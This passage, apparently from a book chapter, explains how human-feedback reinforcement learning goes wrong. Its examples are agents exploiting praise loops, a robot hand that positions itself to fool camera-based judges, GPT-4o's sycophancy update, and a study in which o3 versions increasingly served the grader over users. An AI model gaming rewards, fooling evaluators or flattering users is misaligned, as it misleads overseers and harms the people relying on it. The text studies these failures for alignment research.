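pace: 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.5 × 0.99³ + … = 25.4

Each lap earns the robot about half a point, and docking would end the rewards, so it never docks. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards of +1 and −0.5 on each square, and goes straight to the dock.

The problem starts at discount factors well below 0.99. When the robot is one step from the dock, going in earns 1. Stepping back, forward again and then in earns −0.5 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.82, and each further detour then increases the total again. With this trainer, Sophie's discount factor of 0.75 would be safe, but 0.9 would not.

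A bigger reward at the end could fix this, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the last step would have to be about 25 to make docking worthwhile. The trainer could instead punish each step back almost as heavily as they praise each step forward, but they would have to do it every time, and most trainers give more praise than punishment.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated cyclist rode in circles because each loop earned it more reward. Potential-based rewards prevent this by making the gains and losses around a loop cancel out. A designer can ensure this with a formula, but a trainer with one key for reward and another for punishment would have to balance them by hand.

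### Do people's rewards add up?

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people's feedback contains loops like this. They compared two ideas of what a teacher expects from a learner. If the teacher expects the learner to maximise reward, the teacher has to make sure that the right behaviour earns the highest total. If the teacher expects the learner to read feedback as a message, praise means "that was right", punishment means "that was wrong", and the total doesn't matter. Both ideas lead to the same feedback when the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever. They lead to different feedback only if the learner can return to where it started.

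The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden, which it had to avoid. Thirty-nine people watched 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and rated each move on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

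The researchers then added up each person's feedback for one loop, in which the dog takes three correct steps along the path, turns down through two garden tiles and steps back to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Their rewards for following the path and leaving the garden outweighed their punishments for entering it.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), the longer account of this experiment, addresses the objection that summing the slider values could be misleading because a scolding might hurt a dog far more than praise pleases it. To account for this, the researchers had asked the participants what a dog would prefer. Thirty-five of the 39 thought that it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. When the researchers used these answers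 instead of the sums to assess the loops through the garden, they again found that 36 people had created at least one profitable loop. A program with a discount factor of 0.99 would have found something to exploit in the feedback of 38.

The participants fell into two main groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the message idea predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house. Neither idea predicted this, and it creates an even easier loop, because the dog can earn praise by walking up and down the path. Few of these 16 had misunderstood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn.

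Ho and colleagues also checked whether mixing spoken and physical feedback on the slider had confused people. They gave 40 new participants only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and another 40 only spoken feedback. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the spoken group created loops that an agent could repeat for a net reward, so people used even biscuits and shocks to comment on the agent's actions.

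### What did trainers do when the learner exploited them?

People who judge 24 different dogs never see any of them go round in circles. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script that made it improve, and on the last day it walked the loop through the garden. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

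Another 41 people trained a dog that did the task perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the total averaged +0.19, not significantly different from zero. But people still gave about +0.4 for each correct step along the path.

These results also bear on whether feedback follows the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Praise for correct steps fell as the dog improved, as it would if feedback followed the advantage. But people were still praising correct steps by the seventh perfect day, when those steps had zero advantage because they were what the dog usually did. Some of the decline could also be due to people getting tired.

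In the most realistic experiments, the dog actually learned. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each. Each person trained one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about the right action, much like the programs built by Loftin and colleagues. In the first version, the dog moved at random 20% of the time. The second left out the random moves, and the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

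By the end, people had taught all six programs to stay on the path (or the wooden floor) most of the time. But trainers were much more likely to get a program to the goal if it treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth along the path, collecting praise, without reaching the goal.

The trainers could see this happening and had been told that their bonus depended on how well the learner did. Yet they didn't cut rewards for steps along the path any more than trainers of the other programs did. In the first version, they even gave slightly more reward to the reward maximisers that planned ahead.

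A simulated trainer could teach all six programs the task by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house and punishing it for entering the garden or walking backwards, so the task itself was not the problem.

Some of the reward maximisers learned by trial and error. Others planned, using a map of the yard to work out the route with the most reward as soon as the feedback changed. In all three versions, people had less success with the planners, which were better at maximising reward and so found the loops sooner.

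These experiments are strong evidence that people's feedback doesn't suit a reward maximiser, but weaker evidence that people think of feedback as a message. Someone who simply judged each step, without any theory of how the dog learns, would create the same loops. A hundred steps also gives people little time to work out why the dog keeps turning round. Ho and colleagues note that praise can't be a purely arbitrary sign, since people would be unlikely to use a shock to mean "correct", and that people may mix both kinds of teaching.

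### Feedback as advice about value

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that reading feedback as a message is also the better way to learn. Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Honey is a reward because eating it is pleasant in itself, while walking to the shop that sells it has value because it leads to that reward. A learner on its own has to work out value from the rewards it happens to come across, but a teacher may already know what is valuable and can pass this on directly.

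Suppose someone wants a pigeon to peck a button and gives it food for each of its first two steps towards it. The pigeon can infer that the button is worth reaching if it treats the food as information about value. But if it only tries to get as much food as possible, it also gains from stepping away from the button, because it can then step forward again for more. The teacher now has to punish every move that might let the pigeon repeat the rewarded steps, and the number of such moves grows with the task.

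The theory also explains behaviour that outlasts the feedback. A writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may keep writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading, whereas a reward maximiser would stop once it learned that the praise had ended. Ho and colleagues suggest that a learner can even adopt the teacher's tastes. For example, a girl whose father praises her for sharing her toys may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

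This kind of learning requires the learner to work out what the teacher has in mind. The researchers think this is why people reward and punish each other constantly while other animals seldom do.

For an artificial agent, the theory leads to much the same conclusion as Knox and Stone's argument that a key press resembles an action value more than an ordinary reward. But the theory describes how learning from a teacher ought to work and doesn't test how anyone learns. The 2019 article leaves open whether children and dogs read feedback as messages. It suggests that they probably do, because people manage to teach them even though the feedback is full of loops that a learner could exploit. Another possible explanation is that a dog cares mostly about the next few seconds, in which case it wouldn't exploit those loops however it interpreted praise.

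### Why far-sighted agents avoid the goal

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone studied how far ahead an agent should look. They gave the name "positive circuits" to the loops that arise when a trainer rewards generously and the agent has a high discount factor. These loops probably explain why all 19 agents trained on the recorded mountain-car feedback failed at a discount factor of 1, which counts future feedback in full. At 0.99, 18 still failed.

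Because those trainers had never worked with a far-sighted agent, Knox and Stone then had people on Mechanical Turk give live training to agents with different discount factors. The trainers used two keys to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

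The program learned a model of human reward, H, in the same way as TAMER. It then used H as the reward and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step. This kept the robot's behaviour close to the best possible for the feedback it had received, so any failure came from what it was trying to maximise rather than from maximising it badly.

Performance got steadily worse as the discount factor rose from 0 through 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1. Of the 42 trainers, 35 had created at least one loop in the maze where praise outweighed punishment, including half of those who had given more punishment than praise overall.

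The robots that received the most praise relative to punishment were often the ones that never reached the water. With γ at 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment. With γ at 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, and agents succeeded only with trainers who gave relatively little praise. One trainer of a robot with γ at 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

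Knox and Stone's result doesn't necessarily contradict Ho and colleagues' finding that trainers don't adapt to learners that exploit them. Ho and colleagues measured the reward people gave for a correct step, while Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and punishment. A robot that goes in circles makes more wrong moves, so even a trainer who never changes their habits will punish it more often. Some trainers clearly did adapt, like the one who gave up on praise, but we can't tell how many from the overall balance.

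### What changes if the task never ends?

In the corridor, the robot avoids the dock because docking ends the praise. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) examines the difference between tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely. A designer can turn the first kind into the second by moving the robot back to the start whenever it reaches the goal, and having the program include rewards from later runs when it adds up future reward.

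The robot in the corridor can then earn +1 on every step forever by repeatedly walking to the dock. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, far more than it would get from pacing. The table also includes a trainer like the 16 people who rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path.

| Feedback | Finish, and the run ends | Finish, and start again | Pace back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
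| +1 for a step forward, −0.5 for a step back | 2.97 | 100 | 25.4 |
| +1 for any step in the corridor | 2.97 | 100 | 100 |

If the task never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a general surplus of praise is harmless. But removing the end doesn't help if the robot can earn as much per step by going in a loop as by taking the proper route. With the trainer who praises every step, the robot has no reason to prefer the dock.

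Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the largest share of full successes came at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone had consistently trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

The researchers also tested what the successful agents had learned. They first started each agent from ten different squares off its usual route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual route just before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0.

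TAMER considers only the trainer's next button press, so it gives up the advantage of looking further ahead. But a trainer who praises every good move mostly teaches the agent those moves rather than the goal, and more than half of the far-sighted agents still failed once their route was blocked.

The remedy also requires the program to recalculate the value of every square, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that searched up to 40 steps ahead along routes from the robot's current position and mostly updated nearby squares. The typical robot took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full version. All values started at zero and praise had raised the values of the squares the robot already knew, so unvisited squares looked worse and the robot stayed where it was. With this version, removing the end of the task no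 longer made a clear difference.

Trainers can also use a cruder remedy and punish everything the robot does. A robot that receives only punishment does best by ending the run as soon as possible, so it will go to the water if that is the only way to end it. Knox and Stone prevented this in their last experiment by adding a pit that also ended the run and was closer to the start than the water, which made the pit the better choice for a robot that is always punished.

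When the task in this maze ended at the water or the pit, the program with more limited planning did better than the one that planned thoroughly. They attribute this to the weaker planner being less likely to find the loops that gave a net positive reward. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' result that the best reward maximisers were the hardest to teach.

For practical use, Knox and Stone recommend agents that consider only the immediate reward. They see far-sighted agents in tasks without an end as more promising for research. Both recommendations are based on experiments with small mazes and a simulated car, and they warn that different instructions, keys or tasks might change the results.

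### A hand in front of a ball

All these remedies assume that the trainer judged each action correctly. That assumption failed in one experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), in which people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The clips showed the scene from a single camera, so people found it hard to tell how far away the hand was. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

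The training method doesn't require the program to have any notion of deceiving people. The program tried different movements, and the reward model gave high scores to those that people preferred. Hovering where it looks like a grasp from the viewer's angle is easier than actually grasping, so the program found that movement first.

Changing the discount factor would not have helped, because the illusion earns approval immediately, so even an agent that considers only the next press would learn it. Treating each judgement as evidence would not have helped either, because everyone who watched from this camera had the same reason to be wrong.

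The researchers solved this particular problem by adding lines to the picture that helped the trainers judge depth. With Nexi, the robot, not the trainer, had lacked information when the cameras lost the object. In both cases, the designers had to notice that the person and the program were judging different things, and neither the amount of praise nor the agent's score would have shown this.

A coded reward, as used in TAMER+RL, can also correct the errors of a trainer who is misled by appearances. For example, a sensor in a robot's fingers would detect that they weren't touching anything, even if the trainer thought they were. But designers often use human feedback because they have no such measure.

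### When approval isn't the goal

A trainer may also see the behaviour correctly, give sincere feedback, and still approve of the wrong thing. In the best-known recent example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

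OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

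The users who pressed thumbs-up understood what they had read and liked it, and the program interpreted their ratings correctly. But a thumbs-up didn't measure whether the answer was good for them. The ratings were only one of several changes in the update, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy they caused.

The trial with users is the most worrying part of the account. If it measures approval, as the training did, it can't detect a model that has become too good at getting approval.

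*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) separated approval from the goal by teaching several versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the grader of their work wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions were saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more inclined to do what earns a high score, even when it had been told that its users or developers wanted something else.

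This is evidence about graders in general, which can be programs as well as people. It comes from one training run and beliefs the researchers had planted. It doesn't show how often the models people actually use would make the same choice.

### What carries over from button training?

In a strict positive reward cycle, an agent repeatedly returns to an earlier state to collect the same praise again. A chatbot that receives one rating for a whole answer cannot do this. The problem could return if a designer rewarded the total number of thumbs-up in a conversation, because the chatbot might then gain more by keeping the user talking than by settling the question.

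Knox and Stone's main remedy is to have the agent consider only the next piece of human feedback. This protects it from loops because each piece of feedback is roughly right. The same remedy wouldn't make a chatbot flatter any less, because users give flattery a thumbs-up immediately.

The finding that better maximisers can do worse probably carries over. In the yard and in the maze, people's feedback was good enough for learners that took each judgement at face value or weren't very good at finding loops that earned reward. It failed with learners that searched thoroughly for ways to get more reward. Similarly, in the grader experiment, more training led to more attention to the score. The three studies measured quite different things, so they don't establish a general law. But a designer can't assume that feedback which worked with a weak learner will work with a stronger one.

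It would also be unwise to rely on the people who give the feedback to notice the problem. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' study watched one dog, had a clear goal and expected their pay to depend on results, yet most kept rewarding the dog for walking up and down the path. Chatbot users have less information, because each sees only their own conversations, and an agreeable answer looks like a good one. Only someone who compares many conversations and judges them by something other than the ratings can see that the model has changed.
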